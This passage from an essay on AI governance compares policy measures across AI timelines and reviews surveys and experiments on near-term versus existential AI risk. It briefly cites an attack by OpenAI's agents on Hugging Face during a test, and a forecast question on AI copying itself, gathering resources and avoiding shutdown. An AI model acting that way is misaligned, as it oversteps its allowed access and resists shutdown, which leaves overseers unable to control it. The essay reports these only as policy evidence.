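| Incident reporting | Warns of dangerous behaviour before companies build stronger models | Shows which products and uses cause most harm |
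| Technical experts in government | Can follow fast progress inside companies | Can write better rules for each industry |
| Independent audits | Check models during training | Help buyers and regulators judge products |
| Whistleblower protection | Makes a secret surge in AI abilities harder to hide | Exposes ordinary corporate misconduct |

Incident reporting brings benefits unusually quickly, since a report can help other companies and their customers within days. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that existing incident databases draw on news stories, which cover only what journalists happen to notice. Systematic reporting would also become more useful over time, because several years of reports would give governments some of the past cases they need for sounder estimates of common harms. The reports would help much less in estimating the risk of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

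People who agree that AI incidents should be reported may still want different reporting systems. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 needs reports within days, including reports on unreleased models, while someone who expects slow change cares more about failures in hospitals, banks and schools. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that limits in the law could leave some unreported. Its main example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July that would set up a voluntary reporting system, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

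Expertise in government takes longer to produce benefits because officials have to recruit people whom AI companies pay far more. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, a set of European policies meant to work across different AI futures, recommends salaries close to the industry's. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from April 2026, argues for building this capacity before it is needed, while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. It assumes, among other things, that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that what such AI could do is deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight will inevitably be needed. The argument is strong for hiring, which is easy to reverse, but weaker for delaying rules, because a government that expects AI to surpass human experts by 2028 may not be able to write them later.

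Marsh would start with a joint committee of Congress that has two years to investigate how the country should prepare for rapid AI progress. The committee could be useful even if AI surpassed every human expert before the two years ended, because it could hold hearings and subpoena company leaders in its first months.

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They blame this inaction on the number of people who can block a decision in the US government and the difficulty of getting many agencies to work together. Different forecasts can't explain it. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, while resilience needs laws, money and years of cooperation. An impatient government may therefore choose restrictions even if it expects AI to change the world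 slowly.

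## Experiments and surveys on near-term and long-term concern

Critics of work on existential risk often say that it draws attention away from harms AI is causing now. People tend to describe this as a dispute between "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, pointed out that researchers use these labels for four different choices:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
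- **Impacts:** whether to look at immediate effects on society or effects far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to work on problems that people understand fairly well or on more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or concentrate on the largest.

A problem with an AI system already in use can have long-term effects. Suppose banks use a biased algorithm to decide who gets a mortgage. Families who can't buy a home have less to leave to their children, and the resulting inequality could last for generations. A funder who sorted projects by label would count work on this problem as near-term and might never ask about the later effects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further, arguing that harms from existing systems could make other existential risks worse, though it doesn't estimate by how much.

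A planning horizon is how far ahead a funder counts impacts, while an AI timeline is a forecast of when capabilities will arrive. When timelines were long, a funder with a three-year horizon would have ignored advanced AI. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a short horizon no longer implies a focus on today's systems, because the same funder has to consider a possible loss of control over AI by 2029 as well as this year's AI-enabled fraud.

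### Whether extinction headlines distract people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

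Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted P value, in brackets, is roughly the chance of seeing a change this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
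|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

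The experiments show no consistent sign that the existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Distraction should have lowered the ratings for immediate harm, but only one fell. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. In the larger June experiment, the same rating rose slightly, though a small drop is still possible because the unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4.

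Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. This may be partly because the question covered only the next ten years. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 should rate it as unlikely by 2034, however worried they are.

### Public concern and public budgets

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats these results as a refutation of the distraction claim. But people can rate every risk highly in a survey, while a legislature has limited time for hearings. The participants were members of the public who had read five headlines, so their answers can't show whether a ministry moved inspectors from fraud to catastrophic risk, a legislator dropped a bill on discrimination, or a young researcher chose a different thesis.

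The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make well-documented harms less visible. That could happen even if the public stayed just as worried about those harms.

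Other critics argue that talk of existential risk attracts investment in AI, and that the resulting hype distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people worry about existential risk. It also doubts that more investment would make companies ignore present harms, since those harms can damage their brands. It accepts that executives who oppose regulation and promise to regulate themselves could be a real distraction.

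To test the claim for a government, researchers would need records of budgets, hearings and staff time. They would also have to decide whether to measure shares or amounts, because the share for present harms can fall while the amount rises. For example, if an agency's budget grows from $100 million to $150 million because politicians fear extinction, it can give 30% to catastrophic risks and still have $105 million for everything else.

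Concern about present harms might help people with longer horizons. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. A campaigner who mainly fears a catastrophe in the 2030s might therefore talk about unemployment, so her public messages would be poor evidence of her planning horizon.

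### A disagreement that depends on the end date

How much people seem to disagree about AI can also depend on how far ahead a question asks them to look. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024). The worried group were experts on AI or its risks, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read, debated and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

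The sceptics and the worried participants hardly changed each other's minds. At the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. Yet both groups were about 90% confident that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. They disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

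Rosenberg and colleagues then added the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in average well-being to the bad outcomes they asked about. They also asked about the next thousand years.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | About 170 | 20 |
| Wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
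| Wider set of bad outcomes by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The top and bottom rows differ in outcomes as well as horizon, so comparing only those two doesn't show that the longer horizon nearly removed the disagreement. In the second row, the set of outcomes is wider but the horizon is still 2100, and most of the disagreement has already disappeared when measured as a ratio. In percentage points, the wider set of outcomes makes the gap larger, and the longer horizon then cuts it by almost two thirds.

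The longer horizon has this effect because the groups expect trouble at different times. The sceptics gave a 12% chance of a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The worried group gave 3% and 1% for the same periods. If we add up each group's median answers for the three periods, about 80% of the sceptics' risk comes after 2100, compared with about 10% of the worried group's.

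The worried group's forecast looks much like Sagan's time of perils, so someone who shares it and values the distant future has a strong reason to reduce the risk this century. The sceptics' forecast gives more reason to build institutions that last for centuries, but much less reason to study particular AI systems in detail now, because Ord's nearsightedness argument is very strong when most of the danger is more than 70 years away.

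New evidence may not settle the dispute soon. One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates. A positive answer would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

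Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between them isn't representative of experts in general. Nobody can check their forecasts for 3023, and many participants said they had little confidence in them.

### Surveys of dates and priorities

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was close. The real disagreement, as Prunkl and Whittlestone note, was about whether work on the danger was already important and feasible, and a survey about dates alone can't settle that.

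In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about both dates and priorities. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. More than half thought AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority. So the researchers, as a group, expected human-level AI to be decades away and still wanted more safety work.

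The dates depended heavily on wording. Researchers asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave answers that implied 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the combined date from 2047 to 2116. Measurements this unstable could easily hide a real link between people's timelines and their priorities.

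*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 42% of 111 AI experts agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86. But the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about what matters. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could agree because 2045 is far away, or disagree because preparation will take 20 years. The survey also asked when respondents would like AGI to be built, but not when they expected it to be.

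In the same survey, 77% said technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both statements, which means many experts think researchers should be concerned about a danger even if it is distant. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship.

Field also had participants read one of four passages. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future, and another was a news story that didn't mention AGI. None of the passages clearly changed people's beliefs. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

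Other surveys fix the horizon in their questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk, from a list of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), centralised power (24%) and disinformation (22%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most common choices were far from a consensus. MxS's *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025) asked 48 experts which projects would have a substantial impact within two years if money and talent were unlimited. The two-year limit ruled out a programme that trains students for eight years, whatever the experts thought of it. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research by importance and tractability, which helps a funder choose among research projects but not between research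 and policy.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked members of the Swedish public when they expected AI to transform society. It raises the possibility that people who think transformative AI is unlikely will support too little long-term safety work, but it didn't test this.

The main results of these surveys don't show whether people who expect advanced AI sooner would fund different work. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in work on existential risk answered questions about both timing and funding. They gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

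That is the pattern Taylor and MacAskill's advice would produce, but the expected dates may not have caused it. People who expected earlier dates also tended to see a higher risk of catastrophe, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). Those who wanted less spending on takeover may have thought it was already well funded compared with other problems, such as people using AI to seize power, which 73% of the group wanted to spend more on. All the respondents were also going to the same invitation-only meeting, and many had probably read the same arguments. When they chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, policy and advocacy were popular choices and only 15% chose technical safety research. The published results don't divide those choices by expected date.

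An experiment could separate the effect of the date from these other influences. Researchers could ask funders to divide a fixed budget among the four kinds of intervention, telling a randomly chosen half to assume that transformative AI will arrive in 2028 and the other half to assume 2045. The difference between the two groups' allocations would show how much the date alone changes what funders say they would support, but not how they would spend real money.
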